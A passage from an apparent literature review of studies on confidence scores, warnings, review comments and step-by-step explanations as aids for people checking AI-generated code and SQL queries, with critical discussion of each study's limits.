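This is weak evidence that asking helps programmers. A larger language model, not the undergraduates, answered the clarifying questions. The assistant that asked also had more information, which would improve almost any answer. The study measured preferences and perceived correctness, not whether anyone caught an error. The small model also took an average of 133 seconds to write its questions. Few programmers would wait that long, though faster hardware would shorten the delay.

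*Interactive Prompting Assistant* (Le, Le-Anh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that asks questions while the developer is still typing. A small model monitors the text and calls a larger model when there is enough evidence of a problem. The larger model then either writes a question or writes nothing. For example, if a developer describes a checkout page without mentioning failed payments, the assistant might ask what should happen when a payment fails.

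The tests used 100 software tasks with 353 missing, ambiguous or contradictory requirements. Adding these early questions to a round of questions at the end raised the share of problems dealt with by 4.5 to 13.0 percentage points. The early questions worked mainly as reminders of omitted requirements and were less effective at fixing ambiguities and contradictions. Language models played the developers, so the tests can't show whether people would find the interruptions useful or start ignoring them.

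*Can Code Language Models Learn Clarification-Seeking Behaviors?* (2025) assumes that every clarifying question gets a correct answer. The study by Chen and colleagues suggests that this is unrealistic. Beginners in that study only had to say whether a column was relevant, but they were wrong about one time in nine on the hardest questions.

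## Do confidence displays make people check less?

People accept wrong answers more often when the answers are labeled high confidence than when they are labeled low confidence. It is much less clear whether they also put less effort into checking, and the few studies that measured effort found no drop. The direct tests of high confidence labels come from outside programming, while the programming studies mostly tested related aids, such as AI review comments and lists of suspect lines, which can change where people look.

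Automation bias could make a confidence display harmful in two ways. People could accept a wrong answer because its score is high, or miss an error because the display didn't mark it. The first would show up in the answers people accept. To detect the second, researchers have to record where people look and which unmarked errors they miss.

### Confident advice on logic puzzles

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) asked 184 adults to solve 20 fairly hard logic puzzles. For each puzzle, participants first chose one of five answers on their own. They then saw an AI's suggestion, labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could keep or change their answer.

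The researchers simulated the AI with 20 scripted suggestions, ten of which were right. People in a pilot study had solved about 26% of the puzzles alone, so the advice was usually better than a participant's own answer.

On eight puzzles, the confidence label was high for a right suggestion or low for a wrong one. On seven it was the reverse, and on the remaining five it was medium. The paper calls the labels on the first eight puzzles "calibrated", a term that normally describes a whole set of scores. Here it means only that the label matched whether the suggestion on that puzzle was right.

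The results were as follows, with 95% intervals in brackets where the paper gives them:

| Measure | Fitting label | Misleading label | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy after advice (points) | 20 (18 to 23) | 2 (0 to 4) | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| Automation bias | 0.14 (0.09 to 0.21) | 0.46 (0.34 to 0.62) | 0.46 (0.34 to 0.62) | 0.07 (0.05 to 0.12) | 0.14 (0.09 to 0.21) |
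| Conservatism bias | 0.54 (0.45 to 0.66) | 6.29 (4.98 to 7.95) | 0.53 (0.44 to 0.65) | 1.44 (1.11 to 1.86) | 5.96 (4.73 to 7.51) |
| Appropriate reliance | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Rated usefulness (1–4) | 2.21 | 2.09 | 2.48 | 2.24 | 1.87 |

The measure of automation bias here covers cases where a participant started with the right answer and then saw wrong advice. It compares how often participants switched to a wrong answer with how often they kept the right one. By a rough conversion, they switched about one time in eight when the wrong advice was labeled low confidence, and about one time in three when it was labeled high confidence.

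Conservatism bias is the opposite case, in which participants started with a wrong answer and kept it despite seeing correct advice. They did this about a third of the time when the confidence label was high and more than four-fifths of the time when it was low. Appropriate reliance combines the good outcomes, such as accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice.

The labels had a large effect in both directions. Fregosi and colleagues suggest that people rejected right advice with misleading labels partly because they sensed a mismatch. A simpler explanation is that they followed the labels. A misleading label on right advice is a low label, so for right advice the "misleading" and "low" columns describe the same answers. For wrong advice, a misleading label is a high one, so the "misleading" and "high" columns describe the same answers, and their automation bias figures are identical.

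The size of the effect is less certain. Everyone saw the puzzles in the same order with the same labels, so no puzzle was shown with both a high and a low label. Some wrong suggestions may have been more tempting than others. People also showed less automation bias with the medium label than with the low one, which would be odd if only the label mattered.

The experiment shows that people accept more wrong advice when it is labelled high-confidence than when it is labelled low-confidence. It doesn't show that labelled advice is worse than unlabelled advice, because every suggestion had a label. With accurate labels, participants' final answers were more accurate than their first ones. Misleading labels removed nearly all of that improvement, but on average they didn't make final answers less accurate than first ones.

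Two features of the task make the findings hard to apply to code. Participants had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, but a programmer usually sees the finished code first and may never form their own view. A high confidence score could therefore do more harm. A programmer can also run the code, which could expose a wrong answer whatever its score.

Fregosi and colleagues cite earlier work in which making an AI look more confident than it was sometimes improved people's decisions. This is plausible when the AI is more accurate than the person and the person is too reluctant to follow it. For someone reviewing code, inflated confidence would mean accepting more of the AI's code, including code with bugs.

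### Traffic lights for quotations

Fregosi and colleagues recorded people's answers but not how they checked. In *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) recorded some of the checking. They asked 26 professionals in film, journalism, games and related fields to develop climate stories with an AI assistant that quoted from 162 research documents.

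Each person worked for 20 minutes with a plain version and 20 minutes with one that underlined the quotations in green, yellow or red. Green meant a close match with the source text, yellow a partial match and red a weak one. Clicking an underlined quotation opened the source at the right place. Both versions had numbered badges that showed details of the source and opened it.

People did not check less with the colours. They opened sources 2.58 times on average, versus 1.77 in the plain version, and kept them open for 192 seconds, versus 105. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.256 and p = 0.177), but they made significantly more visits of under 30 seconds (1.31 versus 0.35, p = 0.040).

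People also moved the pointer over citations six times as often in the version with coloured underlines as in the plain version (21.35 versus 3.46 times on average). This is weaker evidence of extra checking than it seems, because 525 of the 555 hovers were on the underlines, which the plain version didn't have. Hovers on the numbered badges fell from about 90 to 30 in total.

The colours did seem to direct attention sensibly. Among the 18 people who hovered over both low- and high-confidence underlines, the low-confidence ones got 3.24 hovers each on average, compared with 0.86 for the high-confidence ones. The extra attention was justified, because when the researchers checked the 84 quotations with yellow or red underlines, 79 were wrong, including 37 that the model had made up. Hardly any of the confidence scores for code come close to that accuracy.

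Trust also rose, from 4.58 to 5.11 on a seven-point scale (p = 0.036). The researchers didn't check the green quotations or count the errors left in people's scripts, so it is unclear whether the higher trust was deserved. The coloured version also added clickable quotations and a map of the documents, so the colours alone may not explain the results. Still, a display with accurate warnings raised trust here without any sign that people checked less.

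By contrast, the shading that Villavicencio and colleagues tested on medical answers raised agreement without improving accuracy. It was also much worse than these underlines at indicating errors.

### Told that the code was insecure

Programmers can also accept bad code after a clear warning. In *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers' Security Behavior*, Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025) asked 76 freelance developers to store users' passwords. In three of the four conditions, developers had a ChatGPT lookalike that the researchers had set up to suggest MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break quickly.

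The researchers tried reminders about security, warnings that the AI's suggestion was insecure, and official guidelines on storing passwords. All three improved awareness of security. But 32% of the developers who were warned about the suggestion still accepted a weak solution. They mistakenly thought it was secure, and many were confident in their choice.

These warnings were like a very low confidence score, but more informative, because they were always right and named the type of problem. If about a third of developers still accept weak code after such warnings, a small "40%" beside the code probably won't stop them all either. The 32% doesn't measure how much the warnings helped, since that depends on how many developers would have accepted the code without them. *From Preventive to Reactive* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result as a reduction in insecure code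 from the prompts and guidelines.

The experiment also can't show how developers would have treated a warning on good code. This matters in a real assistant, where some warnings will be wrong.

A clear goal may help more than a general sense of doubt. In *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026) gave a similar password task to 80 freelancers and, in a separate lab study, 21 students, and told some of them to store the passwords securely. Among the freelancers, this instruction significantly improved security, and it still worked when they were also told to use an AI tool.

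Many participants said they distrusted AI on security, citing outdated information and possible vulnerabilities, yet they often copied and pasted its code. A display that only makes people feel more doubtful might therefore affect their stated trust in the code more than how they use it.

Bappy and colleagues interviewed 15 professional developers and watched them work with a Gemini 2.5 Pro assistant. The developers trusted routine code and security-critical code to a similar degree. None mentioned security in their first prompt, even when they had just explained the relevant risk in the interview.

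A confidence score would not fix this by itself, because it estimates how likely the code is to be correct, not how much damage an error would cause. A function that verifies passwords needs much more checking than one that formats dates, even if both score 90%.

### Reviewers who looked in the same places

The most useful programming experiment on the second kind of harm tested review comments. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) compared 72 reviews by 29 developers, nearly all of them working professionals. The developers reviewed Java and Python programs of 75 to 528 lines, in which the researchers had planted 48 issues, ranging from duplicated code and misleading documentation to logic bugs.

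Some reviews started with no comments. Others started with comments from ChatGPT Plus, which used GPT-4 at the time. The rest started with a complete list of the planted issues, which the researchers had written themselves but presented as automated. Reviewers could delete, change or add to any comments they received.

| Average per review, unless stated | No comments supplied | ChatGPT's comments | Complete list |
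|---|---|---|---|
| Issues supplied | n/a | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Time in minutes | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Reviewer's confidence (1–5) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

ChatGPT's comments covered 42% of the planted issues on average, but reviewers who were given the comments found no more of those issues than reviewers who worked without them. If they had searched as well as the other group and added what they found to ChatGPT's list, their total should have been higher. Tufano and colleagues conclude that the comments biased where people looked.

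That's probably right, but another possible reason for the lack of gain is that the issues ChatGPT missed were also the hardest for people. One of them was a serious bug that converted numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of 16.

The data on lines suggest that ChatGPT's comments changed where reviewers focused their attention. Individual reviewers commented on about as many lines with ChatGPT's comments as without, but different reviewers commented more often on the same lines. In the Java version of a number converter, for example, three unaided reviewers raised eight issues at places that neither of the others had marked, while three reviewers with ChatGPT's comments raised only three such issues.

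A second review adds less when both reviewers start from the same marked lines. Confidence highlights could have this effect, since every reviewer would see the same lines marked as doubtful. This matters most for teams that rely on a second reviewer to catch what the first one missed.

The reviewers still searched for issues themselves, though. On average, they kept 7.1 of ChatGPT's issues and added nearly five of their own, for a total of 11.8 in their final reviews. Average review times were longer with comments, but no difference in time was statistically significant.

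The extra issues were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated the severity of the issues from 1 to 3. Those that only ChatGPT had added averaged 1.6, compared with 2.2 for the planted ones. The raters often disagreed by a point, so these averages are rough.

The experiment was too small to settle whether the comments helped or hurt. The estimated odds of finding a planted issue were almost the same with ChatGPT's comments as without, but the standard error implies a 95% interval from about half the odds to double. Tufano and colleagues warn that the study may have too few reviews. They recommend showing automated comments only after the reviewer has finished a first pass, which would keep the reviewer's own search separate from the automated one.

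A review comment describes a problem in words, while a confidence highlight shows only that the model's confidence was low. ChatGPT's comments also had no confidence scores attached. But comments and highlights both leave most of the code unmarked, and people can assume an unmarked line is fine, as some participants in the Codex experiment did.

File order and existing comments also steer reviewers' attention. Tufano and colleagues cite an experiment with 106 people in which reviewers were more likely to find a bug if its file came early in the list. They cite another, with 85 people, in which existing comments helped reviewers find certain kinds of bugs they would otherwise have missed. Some steering is unavoidable, so it's better to compare a confidence display with people's existing uneven attention than with a perfect reading of every line.

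### Lists of suspect lines

Tools that point programmers to likely bugs existed long before language models. One family of these tools runs a program's tests and gives each line a suspicion score, ranking lines that run mostly in failing tests at the top. The score measures the program's behaviour, not a model's confidence, but like a highlight, it shows programmers where a bug might be.

Parnin and Orso (2011), in *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?*, gave graduate students two debugging tasks, one in a Tetris game and the other in a larger program that reads XML files. In the main experiment, 24 students each did one task with a ranked list and the other without.

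Students with the list took an average of 12 minutes 42 seconds on Tetris, compared with 14 minutes 14 seconds without it, and 20:16 on the XML program, compared with 22:30. Neither difference was statistically significant. The list clearly helped only the ten strongest students, and only on Tetris (8:51 versus 14:28).

The students jumped around in the list rather than following it blindly, looking for lines that fitted their own ideas about the bug, and some gave up on it after too many irrelevant lines. They also had trouble recognising the bug when they reached it. Of the ten whose clicks on the faulty line were recorded, only one stopped using the tool there. The others kept using it for another ten minutes on average. This is a different problem from overreliance, because the tool pointed to the right line but didn't explain what was wrong with it.

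The list may have improved the quality of the fixes. Some students without it stopped the strange behaviour in Tetris but left the underlying fault in place, and nobody who used the list to fix the bug did this.

A later experiment had much more favourable results. In *"Automated Debugging Considered Harmful" Considered Harmful*, Xia, Bao and colleagues (2016) had 36 professionals fix 16 real bugs in four Java projects of 22,000 to 96,000 lines. One group had a list with the faulty code in the top five, another had a list with it in sixth to tenth place, and the third had no list.

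| List | Bugs fixed | Average time for successful fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Fault in the top five | 98% | 11 minutes |
| Fault in places six to ten | 94% | 16 minutes |
| None | 77% | 26 minutes |

These gains are large and more relevant to working programmers than results from students on two small programs. The p-values are probably too low, because each group had only 12 people and each person contributed up to four bugs. But the difference in time is large enough that it's unlikely to be due to chance.

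The experiment can't show what happens when a list leaves the bug out, because Xia and colleagues simulated the lists and always put the faulty code among the ten lines shown. Most people went through the top five lines in order, but only eight of 24 continued in order to the sixth. Whether people found a bug ranked below the first few lines would therefore depend on what they did after checking those. Several said they would stop trusting the tool at that point.

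One other experiment from that time did find harm. According to Xia and colleagues, *Revisit of automatic debugging via human focus-tracking analysis* (2016) gave students 17 debugging tasks in tiny programs and found that a ranked list slightly weakened their ability to detect faults. Students may not need a list to find faults in programs that short.

In all of these debugging experiments, people began with a visible failure, so they knew a bug existed and had a reason to keep looking until they found it. Someone deciding whether to accept new code has no such reason, and is more likely to miss an unmarked error than these results suggest.

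### When good warnings outweigh lost attention

But a low confidence score can also warn people about answers they would otherwise have accepted. In the logic puzzles, people resisted wrong advice much better when it was labelled low-confidence. Microsoft's short design note *Uncertainty highlighting* presents highlights on improbable tokens as a possible way to reduce overreliance, but warns that such measures can backfire and need testing with the system's actual users.

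Whether the warnings outweigh the lost attention depends on how well the scores track errors. Take the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, 300 of them wrong, with invented catch rates. Suppose a reviewer without a display catches half of the errors, or 150. With a display, she reads the flagged code more carefully and catches 80% of the errors in it, but she reads the rest less carefully and catches only 20% of the errors there.

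A score with an AUROC of 0.83 flags 225 of the wrong outputs and 175 of the right ones, as before. She then catches 180 errors in the flagged code and 15 in the rest, 195 in total. The display has helped, even though she now misses most of the errors in the unflagged code.

An AUROC of 0.60 is near the bottom of the range for the best scores on short Python problems. At that level, the display can flag only about 113 of the wrong outputs while flagging the same 175 right ones. She catches about 90 errors in the flagged code and about 37 in the rest, or about 128 in total, which is 22 fewer than with no display. She behaves the same way in both cases, checking unflagged code less.

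A confidence display is meant to save time by letting people check unmarked code less. This becomes harmful when too many of the errors are in the code that people have been encouraged to skim, and many of the scores tested on code are weak enough to make that a real risk.

Low scores also have a drawback. In the puzzle experiment, low labels made people reject most of the right advice that could have corrected their mistakes. A programmer who reacted the same way would rewrite a lot of working code, so the false alarm rate would rise along with the catch rate.

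### How carefully do developers read, and will they keep doing it?

How much people already check matters too, because a confidence display can only reduce checking that they would otherwise do. Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, surveyed 116 professional developers in Bangladesh and watched 14 developers build an application with their own AI tools. In the survey, 99.1% said they had accepted AI-generated code that later turned out to have a subtle bug, and 93.1% agreed that an AI had solved a problem for them in a way they couldn't explain afterwards.

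The first figure is less alarming than it sounds, because anyone who uses such tools for long enough will accept a bug at some point, just as they will write some of their own. The figure also doesn't measure how often or how closely developers read the code. The developers said that checking took up much of the time the tools had saved, which suggests that at least some of them were still doing it.

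In the survey, developers who reported reading code carefully also reported less automation bias and fewer accepted bugs. Careful reading may protect people, but the survey can't establish this because the answers are self-reported and more cautious developers may both read more and choose safer tasks for the AI.

Stronger models could make people less watchful, since someone who rarely finds an error has less reason to expect one. Citing earlier research on automation, Bappy and colleagues say that people become more biased towards trusting a tool as its average performance improves, which makes them more likely to miss its occasional failures. Their own study didn't test this, because it didn't vary how often the assistant was wrong.

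The experiments with confidence labels and warnings don't settle the question either, because errors were too common in them. Half of the suggestions in the puzzle experiment were wrong, and the assistant's password method was wrong in every session that used it. To find out what happens with a better model, researchers would have to give people long runs of correct code with occasional errors, and compare those who see a confidence display with those who don't. Such a study would need many more tasks per person, because at an error rate of 4%, someone who reviews 50 pieces of code would see only about two errors.

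## What do developers ask of a confidence display?

Most developers say they would find a confidence display at least somewhat useful. They tend to prefer colours to percentages, and they want to know why code is doubtful and to set the confidence threshold themselves. None of the studies in this section measured whether displays with these features help people catch errors, and preferences are a poor guide to that. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites a study in which most participants preferred working with Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, although it didn't make them faster or more successful.

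### Two yellow designs

Besides analysing millions of completions, Koohestani and colleagues studied how an editor should show confidence. They began with three interface designers, who each spent 90 minutes sketching ideas. The designers considered using traffic lights, numbers or highlights to mark tokens, lines, groups of lines and whole snippets. They advised showing very little by default and making sure each signal helps developers decide what to do next.

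Five professional developers then gave 30-minute interviews. They preferred marks inside the editor that cover several lines at a time. A score alone wasn't enough for them to decide whether to accept code, and they wanted reasons more than numbers. All five stressed that users must be able to set the threshold.

From these answers, the team drew two designs and showed them to 153 developers in an online survey:

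- In the autocompletion design, a yellow signal accompanies a suggestion. Hovering over it opens a message that prompts the developer to review the code.
- In the code generation design, the developer asks for code from within the editor, and yellow highlighting marks the lines of medium reliability in the result.

The code generation and autocompletion designs got the same median ratings, with 3 out of 5 for usefulness, 3 for effect on trust and 2 for disruption to work. When developers were asked to choose between them, 51.4% of the 148 answers favored the code generation design, 37.2% favored the autocompletion design and 11.5% rejected both. By a rough calculation, a gap this wide between the two designs would occur about 8% of the time even if developers had no real preference, so the code generation design's lead is fairly uncertain.

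Koohestani and colleagues conclude that developers clearly prefer colours to numbers. The survey couldn't test this because both designs used yellow and neither showed a number, so the conclusion rests mainly on the five interviews. Participants in the Codex experiment also liked shades and disliked exact percentages.

Developers in the JetBrains study showed lukewarm support for a yellow mark on doubtful lines, but the team's general confidence score, which could trigger such a mark, predicted acceptance no better than a constant forecast.

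### A slider for doubt

Demand looks much stronger in a later JetBrains survey. In *Configurable AI Coding Assistants*, Koshchenko, Zakharov and colleagues (2026) asked 56 experienced developers to rate 33 possible settings, including showing confidence or quality scores and hiding completions below a minimum confidence. For each of these two, 87.5% of developers rated the setting useful, but only about 20% said their tools had it. No other setting had a wider gap between perceived usefulness and reported availability.

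The two surveys' results probably differ less than they seem to. Koshchenko and colleagues counted both "moderately useful" and "very useful" as positive, so someone who would give a display 3 out of 5 could easily be among the 87.5%. Respondents also rated the whole list favorably, with 72.6% of all ratings positive. Only 56 of the 3,000 developers invited completed the survey, and they may care about settings more than most developers do.

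Some respondents wanted to adjust the threshold to the task, for example to see weaker suggestions while brainstorming. In follow-up sessions, seven developers described their ideal settings, and those who included a threshold made it a slider. A slider would let people choose how many warnings they see, but the score would not separate correct code from incorrect code any more accurately.

### "It's still a win"

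Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating and Designing for Trust in AI-powered Code Generation Tools*, looked more closely at what developers would do with such signals. They first interviewed 17 developers at one large technology company in the summer of 2022. The developers mostly checked suggestions by reading or running them, which could be slow; one had spent half an hour finding an extra bracket. Their trust in the tool depended on how difficult the task was and how much harm a mistake could do.

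The researchers then showed mock-ups to 12 other developers. One showed a score for the whole suggestion and highlighted low-confidence tokens. Another had a file-level mark that might turn yellow or red if the model was unfamiliar with the programming language or a library.

Developers had mixed views of the score for the whole suggestion. One said that even code with a score of 20% might need only a few changed lines, and that would be "still a win". Another would choose a lower-scoring suggestion if it met their needs better. These two developers wanted to know whether the code was a good starting point, which a confidence score doesn't measure.

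One developer liked the token highlights and would use them to decide which parts of the logic to read closely. This would help only if the highlights marked the right code, and the low-probability highlights in the Codex experiment mostly didn't.

Two developers thought the file-level mark would help them adjust their expectations. One said a low rating would make them more careful when writing code and when using the assistant's suggestions. A file-level mark could suit developers better than a mark on every line, but the mock-up was only a picture. A team would still have to work out how to measure familiarity and test whether it predicts errors.

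One participant worried that people might accept a high-scoring suggestion without thinking or reject a good one because of its low score. People later did both in the logic-puzzle experiment by Fregosi and colleagues.

Wang and colleagues recommend explaining why the assistant has flagged a piece of code. Developers ask for such explanations in nearly every study, but there is little evidence that they help. In Rai and colleagues' study of database answers, the fullest explanations doubled the time people spent and barely changed their accuracy. A short reason for flagging one doubtful line may work better than an explanation of a whole query, but that needs testing.

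### Reviewing a change across many files

The designs so far suit a few lines of code in an editor. In *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) asked what developers need when an agent has changed many files. In a first workshop, 17 practitioners wrote down 64 problems with reviewing such changes and sorted them into four groups. Problems of trust received 12 of the 17 votes for the most dangerous group. One problem was that agents present every part of a change as equally certain, so reviewers feel they have to read all of it with the same care.

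Seven of the practitioners returned to sketch a better tool. Their ideas led to a review in three levels:

1. **Overview:** diagrams show what has changed in the system, and a guided tour explains the agent's choices.
2. **File analysis:** marks show the risk of changing each file and line. Another AI, called the judge, gives red, yellow or green lights for possible bugs and security problems.
3. **Code snippet review:** the tool splits the change into chunks, the smallest pieces that a developer can apply without breaking the program or its tests.

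The risk marks in the participants' sketch are based on the project's history, not on confidence scores. A change to a line that people have rarely edited counts as riskier than a change to one they edit often. This may help with old code, but lines that the agent has just added have no history, and they may be the ones that most need review.

The judge's lights are closer to a confidence display, because green means the code is probably correct. Heander and colleagues acknowledge that the judge is also a language model, so its verdicts need checking too. They would use it to direct the reviewer's attention and leave the decision to the reviewer.

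The team built a prototype of the design and surveyed practitioners. They discarded 54 responses that a language model appeared to have written, which left 43. On a five-point scale, respondents gave the overview an average of 3.50, file analysis 3.69 and snippet review 3.91. Most (72%) said they would use such a tool, and 63% thought it would help them make better merge decisions. Many also wanted traffic-light colours on the chunks to show the model's confidence.

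These ratings measure how appealing the design looked. Respondents watched an animation and didn't review any code, so the ratings don't show whether the design helps people catch bugs. Thirty-five percent of respondents had also taken part in the earlier workshops, so some were rating ideas they had helped develop.

The respondents' expectations about saving effort are also hard to interpret. Compared with their current tools, 63% expected less work overall and 52% expected less work in judging what to trust. Reviewers might save time because the marks lead them to the errors, or because the marks make the rest of the code look safe. Telling these explanations apart would require counting the errors reviewers catch.

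### When a reviewer isn't sure

A survey from October 2026 suggests that many reviewers would respond to doubt about AI-written code by stopping the change. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 people about pull requests, which are proposed changes that a team reviews before merging. Of those surveyed, 78.2% had reviewed at least ten pull requests written mainly by AI.

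The researchers asked what reviewers would usually do if part of a change was probably fine but they couldn't verify it in time. The answers were:

| Usual response | Human-authored change | AI-authored change |
|---|---|---|
| Block it until the doubt is resolved | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Ask for specific evidence | 44.7% | 28.7% |
| Approve it and record the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Ask another reviewer | 11.0% | 16.5% |

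The remaining reviewers said that it varied.

The question was about the reviewer's own doubt, not a warning from a tool. But if reviewers treated a low confidence score like their own doubt, a false alarm could hold up a good change, which is much worse than prompting a second look at a highlighted line. So a display for agents' work may need a lower false alarm rate than one for short completions.

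Reviewers also relied more on their own reasoning when AI had written the change. When asked what most often convinced them to approve a change, 28.5% said working through the critical cases themselves for human-authored changes, and 55.2% said so for AI-authored ones. The share who relied mainly on tests fell from 41.0% to 23.8%. One reviewer wrote, "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code." A model's rating of its own code would probably not persuade that reviewer.

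Reviewers also wanted different information before starting a review depending on who had written the code. A clear statement of the change's purpose was the most common choice in both cases, but fewer reviewers chose it for AI-authored changes than for human-written ones (47.7% versus 70.3%). For AI-authored changes, more reviewers wanted a summary of which parts AI had generated (35.6% versus 11.7%) and a statement from someone who could explain and maintain the code (33.9% versus 16.3%). Rahman and colleagues don't list a confidence score among the options they report, so the survey can't show how it would have ranked.

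These figures are self-reported, and real behaviour may differ. The questions about human-authored changes always came first, which may have led people to answer more strictly for AI. Rahman and colleagues also cite an experiment in which 385 developers decided whether to accept code revisions. Labelling a revision as human or AI work had no clear effect on their decisions. That task was narrower than reviewing a colleague's pull request, so both results could be right, but the experiment is a good reason not to treat 43.9% as the share of reviewers who would actually block a change.

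### What current tools show

Review tools already show many labels, but few are confidence scores in the sense used here. GitHub (2026) announced in May 2026 that Copilot's review comments now carry High, Medium or Low severity labels. According to GitHub's documentation, each review also includes an assessment of whether the change is ready to approve. By default, this assessment doesn't count towards a team's required approvals, but teams can allow Copilot to approve changes.

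Severity describes how much a problem matters, not how likely the comment is to be right. A reviewer who sees "High" knows what to look at first but still has to check whether the problem is real. Code without a comment has no label.

Other products are designed similarly. Heander and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Code tags review findings by severity and that OpenAI's Codex limits its review comments on GitHub to higher-priority problems. Koshchenko and colleagues describe the settings of five popular assistants and mention no confidence score in any of them. Devin is an exception because it shows a confidence rating from green to red.

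Greptile, a code review tool, gives each pull request a "Confidence Score" from 0 to 5. According to its documentation, the score depends on the number and severity of the issues found, the complexity of the change and how well the code fits the rest of the project. The score therefore summarises the review and isn't a calibrated percentage. A 5 could mean that the code is good or that the tool missed its faults.

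Greptile's score can replace a human reviewer, because teams can let the tool approve changes that score 5 out of 5, with an optional limit on how risky those changes may be. One version of Greptile's documentation says that, without a limit, the tool can approve any change with a perfect score. Another version rules out automatic approval for critical changes, such as those to billing or database structure.

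The second version advises teams to start with low-risk changes and allow riskier ones only once they have seen enough automatic approvals to trust the tool. Teams would need to check a sample of those approvals, because an approval that let a bug through looks the same as a correct one until someone notices the bug.

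## Do displays that let people check the output work better than confidence?

Showing people what a query or program does seems more promising than showing them confidence scores, but a non-exhaustive search found no study that compared the two directly. In the best results so far, people using step-by-step explanations they could edit got about 85% of their completed database tasks right, compared with 56% to 68% with two older tools. Much of that gain probably came from better ways to fix a query, and it's unclear how much came from people noticing more errors.

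### One wrong query, four displays

Suppose someone asks an assistant, "What was the most popular destination in the first quarter of 2022?" The assistant writes this query:

```sql
SELECT travel.destination
FROM flight JOIN travel ON flight.id = travel.flight_id
WHERE flight.month = 'January'
GROUP BY travel.destination
ORDER BY COUNT(*) DESC
LIMIT 1;
```

The query counts only January flights and includes every year in the database. Tian, Li and colleagues (2024) give a longer version of this example in *SQLucid*. The table shows what a user might see in four kinds of display, using an invented score and rows.

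| Display | What the user sees | What could give the error away |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | "Honolulu (97% confident)" | Nothing |
| List of steps | 1. Merge the flight and travel tables. 2. Keep the records where the month is January. 3. Group them by destination. 4. Put the largest group first and keep only that one. 5. Return the destination. | Step 2 covers one month, and no step mentions 2022 |
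| Intermediate results | The rows left after step 2, such as "Honolulu, January 2019" and "Paris, January 2022" | All the rows are from January, and some are from the wrong year |
| Links between question and query | "First quarter" is linked to `'January'`, and "2022" is linked to nothing | The wrong link and the missing one |

A low score would have warned the user, but it wouldn't have shown what to fix. The other three displays let someone who can't read SQL compare the query with the question, but the user still has to notice the problem. The missing year is easy to overlook in the list of steps, because all five steps look reasonable and the user has to realise that a sixth should be there. The rows make the omission more obvious.

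Users who find an error still need a way to fix it. If the tool offers a drop-down menu for each link, the user can swap January for another month but can't add a condition on the year. Limits like this explain many of the results below.

### Steps that people can edit

*DIY* (Narechania and colleagues, 2021) presented an early tool of this kind. The tool, short for "Debug-It-Yourself", links the question to the query, explains the query, and runs it on a small sample of the database so that users can check the result by hand. Twelve people tried it in an exploratory study. As Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2023) note in *Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations*, the study reported no objective measures such as completion rates or times, so it can't show whether DIY made people more accurate.

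The 2023 paper introduced STEPS, a tool that explains each part of a query in plain English. It generates the explanation with fixed rules instead of a language model, which could add steps that aren't in the query. If a step is wrong, the user rewrites it in English, and STEPS changes only that part of the SQL. SQLucid, from 2024, builds on STEPS. Users can click a step to see its intermediate result, or point at a column name in the explanation to highlight that column in the database.

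Both papers compared their tool with DIY and with MISP, which asks the user multiple-choice questions about tokens the model is uncertain of. Each participant used all three tools and had ten minutes with each to do up to eight tasks from the Spider collection. The participants came from university mailing lists, and fewer than one in five could write SQL fluently.

| Study | Tool | Tasks completed (of 8) | Completed tasks that were right |
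|---|---|---|---|
| STEPS, 24 people | MISP | 3.0 | 57% |
| STEPS, 24 people | DIY | 5.4 | 68% |
| STEPS, 24 people | STEPS | 6.7 | 86% |
| SQLucid, 30 people | MISP | 3.0 | 56% |
| SQLucid, 30 people | DIY | 5.4 | 67% |
| SQLucid, 30 people | SQLucid | 6.6 | 85% |

The differences between tools were statistically significant in both studies, but the studies may overlap, so it's safer not to count them as independent confirmation. Their results are very similar, both papers report an average session length of 79 minutes, and both quote a participant labelled P12 who made nearly the same remark about learning SQL from the tool.

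The accuracy figures leave out tasks that people skipped or didn't reach. People using SQLucid still submitted about one wrong query per session, compared with nearly two for those using DIY.

With each tool, about half of the first queries were wrong. If the same was true in the tasks people completed, a rough estimate is that they fixed about 70% of the wrong queries with SQLucid and fewer than 40% with DIY. The true figures are probably somewhat lower, because people tend to skip the tasks where the query is hardest to fix.

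### Noticing an error or fixing it?

These results don't show that people notice more errors when they read a list of steps. DIY also explains queries step by step, so the main difference may be what each tool lets people change.

An experiment in the STEPS paper supports this explanation. A script simulated a user who spots every error and describes the right correction. The underlying model wrote 57.6% of its queries correctly. The simulated user raised that to 97.9% with STEPS, but only to 64.7% with DIY and 64.4% with MISP. With the older tools, even someone who never missed an error would have been unable to fix most of them.

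People's confidence ratings fit this too. On a scale from 1 to 7, confidence in the final query averaged 6.42 with SQLucid, 5.29 with DIY and 3.79 with MISP. Tian and colleagues describe the wrong submissions as queries that people believed were right. But average confidence with MISP was slightly below the midpoint, so many people may have suspected an error and submitted the query because they couldn't fix it.

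In a second SQLucid study, eight people used four versions of the tool. They got 81.6% of completed tasks right with only the written steps, and 84.3% when the tool also showed highlighting and intermediate results. With so few people, that gap amounts to about one query. The extra features seemed to make people faster, with each person completing 6.4 tasks on average instead of 4.9.

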